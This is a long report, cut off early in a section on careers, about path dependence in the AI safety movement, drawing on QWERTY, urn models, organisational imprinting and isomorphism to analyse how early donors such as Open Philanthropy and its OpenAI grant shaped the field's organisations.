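# Path dependence in the AI safety movement: how early funders, career pipelines and a copied template shaped its organisations

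## What is path dependence, and how would one recognise it in a field of organisations?

The AI safety movement consists of the people, organisations and donors working to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It began around 2000 with very few of each. A small set of donors, career advisers and people who knew one another then funded, staffed and advised many of the organisations that followed. This report examines the claim that this narrow start influenced which organisations came to exist and helps explain why many of them resemble one another. If the claim is right, the same worries about AI, taken up by other people with other money, would have produced a noticeably different set of organisations. Economists call such a process path dependent, meaning that early, partly accidental events make some later outcomes more likely and hard to reverse.

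### The movement and its neighbours

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the movement to two research groups. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for AI, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. It first aimed to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that outdoes people at any cognitive task), but in 2005 its staff turned their attention to the dangers of AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in the same decade. Members of the two groups wrote most of the early influential articles, and researchers still use concepts they promoted, such as "alignment". Campos and Schiff distinguish these people from those in AI ethics, who focus on issues such as bias, transparency and inequality, though the two camps share some goals.

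The rationalist community is the network that grew around Yudkowsky's writings and the forum LessWrong. Its members try to reason better, value frank discussion of unwelcome conclusions and like to put numbers on moral and factual questions. It formed in the late 2000s and early 2010s, largely out of transhumanism, a movement that welcomes the prospect of a "post-human" future. In 2023 Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson complained that AI safety was a "near-monoculture", a lack of diversity that Campos and Schiff attribute partly to rationalist culture.

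Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, including through the choice of a career. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Much of AI safety's money and staff has come from EA, and so has its dominant funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The three groups overlap, but many people who work on AI safety belong to neither of the other two.

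### The keyboard dispute

The standard example of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, defined a path-dependent sequence as one in which long-past events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the outcome. Around 1870 Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, kept rearranging the keys of his typewriter to make its typebars clash less often. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 of these machines, and rival inventors were already selling typewriters without typebars. Some of those used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row had ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

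David explained this with three conditions. The first, technical interrelatedness, meant that a typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its layout, and touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s, had developed on the Remington. The second, economies of scale, followed from the first, since each QWERTY machine sold made QWERTY training a safer choice for the next typist, and each trained typist made the machine more useful to buyers. The third was that investment was close to irreversible. Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, so manufacturers, who could easily move the keys, adapted to them. Railways are a simpler case. According to *Path dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, new lines nearly always took the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers favoured another.

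QWERTY may not be a case of a market stuck with the wrong standard. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to its best-known rival, the layout that August Dvorak patented in 1932. David had relied on US Navy tests from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. A government test in 1956 failed to confirm the Navy's result (Interesting Thing of the Day, *The Dvorak keyboard layout*).

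Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, defended David using his opponents' figures. Liebowitz and Margolis had cited three ergonomic studies in which Dvorak typists were faster by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent, and saw no clear advantage in these results. Kay replied that in open competition even a small edge should win, unless something blocks the switch. He also calculated that a random layout would have about one chance in 5,000 of putting all seven letters of "typewriter" in the top row, which supports the old story that the layout helped salesmen type the product's name. But Kay was surprised to find that QWERTY was about as good a solution to the jamming problem as its designers could have found in 1873.

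Kay's reply is limited, because a typist who stands to gain five percent may sensibly decline weeks of retraining. Either way, the layout outlived the typebars that were the reason for it. Whether it is worse than the alternatives, and by how much, is a separate question. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David (1997) similarly argued against his critics that path-dependent processes differ in how predictable they are and in whether they lock in. Likewise, the early AI safety network may have shaped the field's organisations without shaping them badly.

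### How rational people get stuck

An established pattern is locked in when leaving it is harder than most actors will accept, even if another would serve better. In *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, Cosma Shalizi says that people stay with an old technology unless the present value of the gain from the new one exceeds the cost of switching.

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how people who each choose sensibly can become locked in to one technology. Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, sets out the steps, and Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, is the published version. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two competing technologies, A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but an adopter gains more from either technology the more people have already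 adopted it.

Suppose that an adopter's natural preference for technology A or B is worth 10 units, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its value. As long as neither technology is more than five adopters ahead, everyone follows their own taste and the lead moves at random. Once B is six ahead, its lead is worth 12 units, and even people who like A better choose B. From then on the lead can only grow. With these numbers, it takes 36 adopters on average for one technology to get six ahead, and someone who knew all the preferences in advance could not have predicted which it would be. A later subsidy can reverse the result only if it outweighs the whole accumulated lead. Arthur also worked through the reverse case, in which each adoption makes the next less attractive (good dam sites run out, for example). In that case the two technologies share the market, and early accidents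 have no lasting effect.

Someone starting an AI safety organisation might prefer a university department or a trade-union model, but still choose the form for which money, trained staff and experienced advisers already exist.

### Balls in an urn

A simpler model, the Pólya urn, shows how early luck changes later odds. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn containing one red and one black ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. David used a general version of this model to describe typists choosing what to learn.

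Suppose the first three draws are all red, which has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. The urn now holds four red balls and one black. The expected final share of red is 4/5 however many draws follow, because adding balls in proportion to the present mix leaves the mix unchanged on average. Black can still recover, but the probability that it ends in the majority has dropped from 1/2 to 1/16. If the urn had started with fifty balls of each colour, three reds in a row would have moved the red share only from 50 percent to about 51.5 percent.

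Every run starts with the same two balls, so the differences between runs come from the order of the draws. For that reason, the commentary that SFI Press published with Arthur's article separates path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions. In the simple urn, neither colour disappears. The mix settles at some share, and before the first draw every share is equally likely. One colour takes over completely only if the advantage of being ahead grows faster than in the simple urn. David cites a theorem by Arthur and two co-authors that under unbounded increasing returns, one colour's share goes to 100 percent with certainty. Which urn AI safety resembles more closely is an empirical question, but a lasting mixture with a lopsided majority would still be path dependent.

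In this field, a ball stands for an organisation, together with its staff, donors and advice. Its colour stands for how its founders set it up. A red ball might be a nonprofit that members of the early network founded with the network's money, and a black ball might be a nonprofit with other founders and backers. A draw happens when a newcomer meets an existing organisation, perhaps by working there, and goes on to start something similar.

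The model fails in several ways. Founders and donors choose deliberately and look ahead, so a form may win merely because people expect it to. One large foundation can add twenty balls at once. The model never removes balls to represent organisations closing, and it leaves out the new ones that a government or a company can add from outside. Most seriously, no colour is better than another, so the model cannot show a type of organisation spreading because it works.

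Because of that omission, a single history of colours cannot show whether early reds made later reds more likely or red was more likely from the start. Suppose someone picks a coin's bias at random, with every value equally likely, and then tosses the coin repeatedly without changing the bias. The sequence red, red, red, black has probability 1/20 from either the urn or the coin, although the coin has no reinforcement. Every other sequence, of any length, is also as likely from the coin as from the urn. AI safety has had only one history, so even a complete list of its organisations by date and type cannot show whether the field is path dependent without evidence about how one founding led to the next.

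### Marks left at founding

The urn model assumes that a ball keeps its colour. The corresponding tendency in organisations is what sociologists call imprinting, the lasting effect of the conditions under which an organisation was founded. The idea goes back to a 1965 essay by Arthur Stinchcombe, and the argument appears in his selected papers as *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (1986). Stinchcombe's example is the urban building trade. European cities had specialised craftsmen, subcontractors and enforceable contracts before the industrial revolution, and builders still organise themselves that way. He gives two reasons, that the form suits the work and that tradition and vested interests protect it. Only the second reason involves path dependence.

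The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies is the best-known attempt to measure such marks. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) describes how the researchers found their firms. In 1994 they listed 676 Silicon Valley technology firms that were no more than ten years old and had more than ten employees, picked 250 and persuaded 109 to take part; later rounds added more. Interviewers asked a founder of each firm whether he or she had had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" at the start, and asked the current chief executive the same kind of question about the present. The answers varied on three points: what would keep staff at the firm, what the founder hired for, and how the firm would control its work. These points allow 36 combinations, but five stood out. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) reports how many founders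 held each.

| Blueprint | What keeps staff | What founders hire for | How the firm controls work | Founders (of 156) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills | Peers and culture | 49 |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 13 |
| Commitment | Attachment to the firm | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 11 |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 |
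| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 5 |
| Other combinations | Varies | Varies | Varies | 70 |

The engineering figure probably runs high, since the coders used its three answers as the default when a founder's reply was unclear.

In *The Road Taken*, an early analysis of 100 of the firms, Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) found that the founder's model predicted which personnel policies a firm later adopted and when, and wrote of "strong path dependence". Founders may have misremembered their intentions in ways that fit what their firms became. The best evidence against this, cited by Hannan and colleagues, is that founders' recollections of their original intentions predicted how heavily administered the firm was years later, while the current chief executive's views did not.

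Many firms did not keep their founder's blueprint, though. Of the 86 firms whose founder had held one of the five named blueprints, 46 had a current chief executive who described the same one. By a stricter count that also includes changes within the leftover group, 49 percent of all the firms had changed something.

Firms that changed their blueprint tended to do worse. Hannan and colleagues followed 154 firms to June 2001, and 28 failed. Firms that had changed their blueprint failed at about three times the rate of those that had not, after allowing for industry, revenue, venture capital and market conditions. Bringing in an outside chief executive while keeping the blueprint made no appreciable difference to the failure rate. Changing the blueprint had no clear effect on whether a firm went public, but among the 42 that did so during the study, it was associated with growth in market value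 about 5 percent lower each month, which compounds to a gap of nearly six to one over three years. Staff departures may partly explain the worse performance. In their 2001 study, Baron and colleagues found that changing the blueprint raised turnover, chiefly among the longest-serving employees, and that turnover hurt later performance.

One should not lean too hard on the factor of three. It rests on 28 failures, and the researchers did not know when each blueprint had changed. Firms in trouble may also be the ones that reorganise. Hannan himself told Rigoglioso (2007), writing for Stanford's business school, that managers often made such changes to cut costs, sometimes under pressure from investors. Against this, the effect on turnover did not shrink when the team controlled for layoffs, financial turmoil and other upheavals in a subset of the firms. I̶n̶

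In AI safety, the nearest equivalent of an investor is a donor, and a nonprofit has no share price, so the effect may differ in size even if its direction is the same.

### Three routes to likeness

Imprinting can explain why an organisation stays as it was, but not why a new one should match those already there. Sociologists explain that through isomorphism, the tendency of organisations in one field to grow alike. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983, reprinted 2000) starts from the paradox that once a set of organisations forms a recognisable field, sensible people who try to change their organisations make them more similar. It names three routes to this similarity: dependence, imitation and shared training.

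Coercive isomorphism occurs when organisations adopt the features expected by those they depend on for money or legal standing. Mimetic isomorphism occurs when managers who cannot tell what works imitate organisations that seem to be doing well. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions, as people with the same training move between employers and bring the same idea of how an organisation should run.

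Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, retells a case that the two sociologists watched themselves, at the New York public television station WNET. The station depended on federal money, which the Reagan administration had cut, and managers felt pressure not to upset their critics in Washington. They brought in consultants, who were recommending the same handful of models to clients all over the country. On their advice, WNET replaced its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure and came to look like any other broadcaster.

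DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to be more alike in fields with concentrated resources, vague goals, uncertain technology and professional staff. AI safety seems to meet the first three conditions. It has a dominant funder, and Campos and Schiff point out that some of the harms it exists to prevent lie in the future, so that people in the field get little feedback on which strategies work. Copying a respected organisation is a reasonable response to that lack of feedback. However, Beckert (2010) observes that this school of theory has concentrated on how institutions converge and much less on how they diverge. A researcher who uses these tools to look for sameness will therefore probably find some.

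Similarity among organisations is also not enough on its own to show path dependence. Coercion, copying and shared training would make a field uniform whichever form came first, even if only one form had ever been workable. This similarity, or isomorphism, supports a claim of path dependence only where the form that everyone copied could have been different.

### Four tests

For the claim about AI safety to stand, four things need to be true of the field's history.

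1. Other starts were possible. Other founders, donors or types of organisation were within reach at the time, and something fairly small decided between them. Rejected proposals, rival groups and near misses would be evidence. If nobody outside one circle would have taken up the problem in the early 2000s, the urn never held a black ball.

2. Early steps reinforced themselves. A grant, a hire or an introduction raised the chance of another of the same kind. Growth alone is no proof, because rising alarm about AI could have produced many organisations independently. The evidence has to be dated links, such as staff of one organisation founding the next with money from the same donor. Signs of crowding would count against the claim: if the tenth organisation of a type found it harder to raise money than the first, Arthur's case of diminishing returns would fit better.

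3. Leaving was costly. Organisations that changed their funder, location or form paid for it, or else stayed put while their leaders could see something better. If they could leave cheaply, the resemblance is closer to a fashion, and new money from elsewhere should dissolve it within a few years.

4. Shared beliefs or practical constraints do not explain the result equally well. People who hold the same view of AI may build similar organisations without ever having met. Anyone who wants to hire machine-learning researchers will look in the few cities where they live, and American charities choose among the legal forms that tax law favours. The most useful comparison is with organisations that have the same aims and face the same constraints, but whose founders and money came from outside the early network. The more those organisations resemble the rest, the less the early network explains.

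## Who paid for the first organisations, and how did one foundation become the main funder?

A few rich individuals paid for most of the early work on AI risk, and they left little record of how much. A 2026 dataset covering the field from 2005 to mid-2026 contains almost no grants from before 2014. The arguments among donors are easier to follow, because Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published his. He declined for several years to recommend the Singularity Institute, and then ran the foundation that became the field's main funder.

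### The first donors

The investor Peter Thiel was the Singularity Institute's lead donor. Campos and Schiff report that he met the founders of DeepMind through Yudkowsky and became the first investor in their company, which set out in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. Thiel was therefore funding both warnings about the technology and an attempt to build it.

The Future of Humanity Institute had the backing of Oxford University. Campos and Schiff date its founding to 2003, but the 2026 dataset lists 2005, the year Oxford opened the James Martin 21st Century School, which housed the institute. The technology writer James Martin paid for the school, so the subject had funding from outside Yudkowsky's circle almost from the beginning. The institute's ideas were less independent of that circle than its funding was, since Bostrom and members of the Singularity Institute had been talking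 on the same mailing lists for years.

In an exchange with Karnofsky published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, explained why he backed the Singularity Institute. He valued its Singularity Summit as a place to air its ideas, and he wanted research that would make advanced AI safer, such as a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that would shut an AI down if its behaviour strayed from what its makers expected. Tallinn admitted that nobody could yet say what such tools were worth, because nobody knew how soon they would be needed. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue. Unlike Tallinn, he was not willing at that point to pay early for work of unknown value.

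### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

In his first published assessment of the institute, Karnofsky said that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor (GiveWell, 2010). He planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more. The following year he asked the institute's staff to list everything they were doing. The first project in his notes had no obvious connection to AI (Karnofsky, 2011). It was the "Persistent Problems Group", a proposed panel of eminent experts who would make sense of the research on topics such as diet and nutrition.

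Karnofsky (2012) published his full critique, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, in May 2012. He considered the institute's claims for the importance of its work wrong and badly argued, and thought the work might even make an AI catastrophe more likely. He also doubted that its structure and staff suited the task. He rejected the common argument that even a small chance of the institute being right would justify giving it money, pointing out that its own representatives asked for support only if their arguments were strong and the organisation effective.

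Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and agreed that many of the complaints were correct, especially those about past competence. He said the institute had not yet answered the others in clear writing, including Karnofsky's suggestion that an advanced AI could work as a "tool" that offers answers and leaves people to act on them. Karnofsky (2012) counted Muehlhauser's candour in the institute's favour. The wider community also took the critique well. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, a LessWrong member called it excellent and proposed discussing each objection in its own thread.

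Karnofsky was still asking questions in October 2013, when he wanted to know who at the institute, by then called MIRI, was doing what. According to the transcript that Open Philanthropy (2013) later hosted, Yudkowsky was next going to describe open problems in "Friendly AI" as quickly as possible, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook. Paul Christiano, a young researcher, was extending some mathematical logic from a workshop the year before.

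Karnofsky, who would later direct most of the field's money, spent at least two years publicly refusing to recommend its oldest organisation, for reasons that its director partly accepted. Friendship alone therefore does not explain the funding that followed. But Karnofsky also learned much about AI risk through that organisation, by attending its conference, interviewing its staff and arguing with its donors. By the time he had money to give, he and the people in this network knew each other well. It is hard to say whether he would have come to the subject without them.

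### Elon Musk's two gifts

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit co-founded by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million that year for research on AI risk. *Longtermist Funders*, a machine-written wiki page and so a weak source, puts the resulting grants at $7 million for 37 projects.

Musk's gift in 2015 was more than eight times the $1.19 million that Open Philanthropy gave to technical AI safety that year. Campos and Schiff describe him and the other new donors of that year as less tied to MIRI's culture. If he had kept funding rounds of research grants on this scale, the field might have had two large funders with different habits.

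Musk moved on to OpenAI instead. Campos and Schiff write that he donated $1 billion to it with Thiel, Sam Altman and others, but the $1 billion was a pledge. Musk himself gave about $38 million, according to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026), an account of his lawsuit against the company. He left OpenAI in February 2018. A claim of path dependence depends on showing that events could easily have gone differently, and this episode looks like the best example in this early history. Another large donor was present, and he left for reasons that had little to do with how well the grants had worked.

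### Open Philanthropy's programme

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Tuna and her husband Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were closely involved in the early years. AI competed for their money with global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and pandemic preparedness, so its budget depended on how the two donors and a small staff compared very different causes.

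Campos and Schiff date the AI programme to 2016, though the first grants came a year earlier. The 2026 dataset gives these annual totals for technical AI safety:

| Year | Open Philanthropy's total for technical AI safety |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | $6.6 million |
| 2017 | $43.2 million |
| 2021 (peak) | $81.7 million |

Open Philanthropy funded several kinds of organisation, although reliance on a single funder can make organisations alike. In 2016 it gave $5.6 million over two years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell had just started at Berkeley. In 2019 it committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Some of its largest grants in these years, like these two, went to university centres led by senior people with established careers. It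 also supported FHI and MIRI, despite Karnofsky's earlier criticism of MIRI.

### The OpenAI grant

The largest item in the 2017 total was a $30 million grant to OpenAI, about 69 percent of the year's figure. That share would be lower if grants were counted when paid, because Open Philanthropy agreed to pay $10 million a year for three years. The 2017 total would then be about $23 million.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) sets out the terms of its grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a broader proposal. OpenAI could spend the money as it liked, and Open Philanthropy received no equity. Karnofsky joined the board, where he and one other member became responsible for overseeing safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis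 of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

Open Philanthropy reasoned that only a few organisations were trying to build transformative AI while also doing frontier research and employing top researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best, and a third lab, Vicarious, possibly did too. If such AI arrived within 20 years, Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also expected close involvement to give safety work more legitimacy and safety researchers better careers. It anticipated that readers would ask why it had not given the $30 million to those smaller groups instead. Part of its answer was that OpenAI had other income, so the grant would not make it dependent on one donor. Open Philanthropy was less comfortable with how much of its other AI grantees' funding it provided.

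Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties matter to the case for the grant because Open Philanthropy had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers. It also consulted other safety groups and AI labs, but it did not say which advisers it meant, so a reader in 2017 could not tell how much of the judgement had come from people who worked for OpenAI.

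Critics objected at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the sum was not meaningful to OpenAI, OpenAI must be getting something else, namely a respected safety funder's public backing. He also calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The annual totals support this, since the other grants from 2015 to the end of 2017 come to about $21 million.

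### Did the $30 million change anything?

Harsher criticism came once OpenAI was leading the race to build more powerful systems. Critics argued that the grant had helped OpenAI succeed and so brought dangerous AI closer.

Moskovitz replied in 2023, after rereading correspondence from the time and talking to Karnofsky. He was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. He thought it would probably have run short of money sooner, then either raised its next round and created its for-profit arm before 2019 or received more from its original donors. If he was right, the grant mainly kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit for a little longer, which most people worried about AI would count as a benefit.

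A participant in the same discussion replied with a simple probability model, comparing research to drawing from an urn. In the model, each attempt at a breakthrough costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of success. An extra $30 million would pay for thirty more attempts. That would raise the chance of at least one success by 26 percentage points if OpenAI had no other money, by about 18 points if it already had Musk's $38 million, and by about a thousandth of a point if it had the whole pledged $1 billion.

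These odds are only illustrative, but they show where the disagreement lies. Moskovitz pointed out that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the $1 billion pledged to it. But Musk paid only about $38 million and left less than a year after the grant, so the pledge was less reliable than it seemed. Moskovitz's stronger argument is that without the grant, OpenAI would have needed to raise only another $30 million, at any valuation, to keep going, and its researchers had the kind of record that attracts investors. The grant seems unlikely to have decided whether OpenAI survived, though it may have changed the timing of what followed by some months.

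The value of the board seat is harder to judge. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but that influence on a board is difficult to prove. He also disputed Hoffman's suggestion that the seat had been bought, saying that young companies normally offer seats to major backers and that Altman had been relaxed about it. The grant's main purpose was influence, and Open Philanthropy had promised informal reviews each year and a fuller one after three years. An effective altruist who later searched its website and the movement's forum found no published review.

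The grant to OpenAI tied the field's main funder to one of the few companies developing the most advanced AI. People on both sides already knew one another, and some of them later left OpenAI to found their own organisations.

### How large was its share?

Estimates of Open Philanthropy's share of the funding differ by a factor of three. The 2026 dataset lists 79 grants worth $764 million, including $177 million, or 23 percent, from Open Philanthropy. In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic who tracks what she calls the "AI doom" ecosystem, published a map in which the foundation accounts for $2.03 billion of $2.88 billion, about 70 percent.

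Much of the gap arises because the dataset's total includes about $339 million from government programmes, nearly all from 2023 or later. The compiler often entered these programmes' full announced budgets, some of which cover four or five years. Counting only philanthropic donors raises Open Philanthropy's share to 43 percent.

The list also covers donors unevenly. It includes all $144 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives much of his money, announced in giving from 2020 to 2025, but only a selection of Open Philanthropy's grants. In the compiler's separate series of annual totals, Open Philanthropy's giving comes to about $305 million up to 2024, close to the $330 million by 2023 that Campos and Schiff report. The selection leaves out much of this giving in some years. The listed grants from all donors in 2020 and 2021 add up to roughly $59 million,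 less than Open Philanthropy's annual total for 2021 alone.

| Basis of the count | Open Philanthropy | All donors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All listed grants, including government budgets | $177 million | $764 million | 23% |
| Listed grants from philanthropic donors | $177 million | $415 million | 43% |
| The same, with Open Philanthropy's annual totals | $305 million | $543 million | 56% |
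| Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 | $2.03 billion | $2.88 billion | 70% |

The 56 percent is probably still too low, because it leaves out all of Open Philanthropy's grants since 2024 but includes other donors' grants from those years.

Weiss-Blatt's total is nearly four times the dataset's, so she must count many grants that the compiler did not. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) described her work as a survey of hundreds of think tanks, nonprofits and other groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the exchange FTX. A count that starts from philanthropists leaves out government institutes, which raises the main donor's share. It may also include general effective altruist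 groups that work on AI only part of the time. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has used her research to argue that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured, but the size of a donor's share cannot show whether that is true.

Even in the early years, funding totals depended on what counted as AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated total spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million, less than a third of the OpenAI grant, so it evidently left that grant out. A broader definition that included the safety teams inside AI companies would shrink every donor's share.

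Before the FTX Future Fund and national governments brought in new money, Open Philanthropy gave far more than other donors by any reasonable count. In 2021 it gave $81.7 million for technical safety, about four times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total giving that year. More recent donor wealth also appears concentrated in AI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have fortunes heavily exposed to AI, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties the next round of giving to the stock-market listings of AI companies.

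### How a lead sustains itself

A funder can stay large simply because its donors are rich. Its funding is path dependent only if each grant makes later grants of the same kind more likely, which could happen in several ways.

The simplest way a foundation becomes the main funder is by renewing its grants. Once it has investigated a group, it can judge the group's next application with less work than one from a group it doesn't know. Redwood Research, a technical safety organisation founded in 2021, received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy that year, $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy had already warned in 2017 that a grantee which gets most of its money from one source may become dependent on that source and accountable to nobody else. The funder must then either give advice that nobody else balances or leave the group with hardly any oversight.

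A shortage of staff probably strengthens the habit of favouring applicants whom trusted colleagues already know, since overstretched grantmakers have good reason to prefer them. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that having too few grantmakers had limited its technical grants, and that it had struggled to hire more. He also said that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding.

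Funders also share information. Open Philanthropy's staff regularly recommend projects to other donors, and a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund said they had mainly deferred to people in Washington in one decision about a policy group. Such advice can spread one funder's judgement through the whole field. Smaller funders can also influence larger ones. Open Philanthropy once decided to recommend $5,000 for an overview of AI safety research after learning of the project from a post by the head of Manifund, a much smaller funder. There are few clear cases of small donors copying Open Philanthropy, so the claim that they do rests more on plausibility than on evidence.

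The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, sought money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures, Longview Philanthropy and Open Philanthropy. All five turned it down, and it stopped operating in 2025. The refusals could mean that the funders followed one another, that they shared the same tastes or that the application was weak. Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy thinking but doubted its political skills. It added that several organisations were doing great work on AI safety advocacy and that there were not enough donors for them all. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders gave a similar reason.

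That is a sign of crowding, which counts against path dependence, at least in this part of the field. But the groups that arrived first would still have an advantage, because they already had their funding when the money ran short.

### Who makes the grants

A funder's habits spread through people who change jobs as well as through its grants. Muehlhauser had to answer Karnofsky's critique in 2012 as head of the Singularity Institute, and later joined Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that made grants for AI governance. One grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's governance team left after two and a half years to work on strategy at another donor, the Astralis Foundation. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers worked at the Center for AI Policy until February 2024, and the fund rejected the Center's application a month later.

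The head of the Center for AI Policy tried to measure how closed this world was. In June 2025 he published a census of the staff who made AI safety grants at the five funders, using their LinkedIn profiles and official biographies. He found nobody on those teams who had made grants at a traditional foundation. The nearest cases were these:

- One person had spent a decade as a chief development officer at a mainstream charity, a job that consists mostly of raising money.
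- Three had worked for a few years as team leaders or front-line staff at mainstream nonprofits.
- Two had held brief and apparently unrelated jobs at mainstream charities.

Longview employed a man who had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for ten years, but he did not work on AI. According to the census, a typical career began with a couple of years of AI safety research, then moved to community-building or a small effective altruist organisation, and then to grantmaking.

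The author had a grievance, since these funders had refused to save his organisation. LinkedIn profiles can also be incomplete. He sent the funders a draft a week before publication, and several people corrected details, but he says none of the corrections changed the main finding.

His larger complaint was that the funders had no proper method. He had spent five years helping counties on the American west coast distribute money for homelessness services, and judges there scored each application against published criteria. The AI safety funders sent him short letters without scores. He thought grantmakers favoured research over political advocacy because it felt more familiar, and he argued that written criteria would prevent this.

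The funders' staff defended relying on judgement rather than formal criteria. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functioning fund used formal criteria, and said that his fund deliberately employed people with different principles. The fund does score applications from −5 to +5, and at one point funded only those that averaged at least 2.9, but each assessor decides what the number means. Another manager there had once favoured estimating how much each project would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but had since concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on judgement. Another objection to formal criteria was that applicants would game any published target, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff.

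The first of these replies is wrong, because some foundations do publish their scoring rules. The other two are stronger in a field where nobody can observe whether a grant prevented a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy had published the considerations it used for governance grants, such as an applicant's track record and cost-effectiveness, but warned that it weighed them together.

Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog, Muehlhauser has defended hiring people without much experience. He wrote that senior and specialist jobs often require several years of experience, but that generalist grantmakers can come straight from a first degree or graduate school. He named four such hires on his team who, in their first 18 months, had directed large sums in grants and contributed to the team's strategy.

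His examples show that young grantmakers can do the job, but not that they choose differently from one another. DiMaggio and Powell's point about shared training suggests they may choose similarly. The census is consistent with that, but it records only where grantmakers worked before. To show that their background shaped their decisions, someone would have to compare the applications they refused with those they funded, and the funders do not publish refusals.

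## How did career advice and student groups decide who entered the field?

Donors could pay for research posts in AI safety, but for years hardly anyone had the training or inclination to take them. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. Two organisations that began in Oxford, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), helped recruit many of them. Open Philanthropy funded both, and in 2020 and 2023 it surveyed people in the field about what had brought them there. Their answers are the best available evidence on how people entered the field, though Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask.

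### Two organisations from Oxford

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and the donors' society Giving What We Can, according to EARadio's *EAGxVirtual 2020*. 80,000 Hours and CEA both date from 2011. 80,000 Hours is named after the length of a typical career, and it treats choosing a job as a way of doing good, much like donating. CEA supports local groups and runs conferences. The two shared a legal parent, Effective Ventures, until April 2025, when 80,000 Hours moved into new British entities with their own boards.

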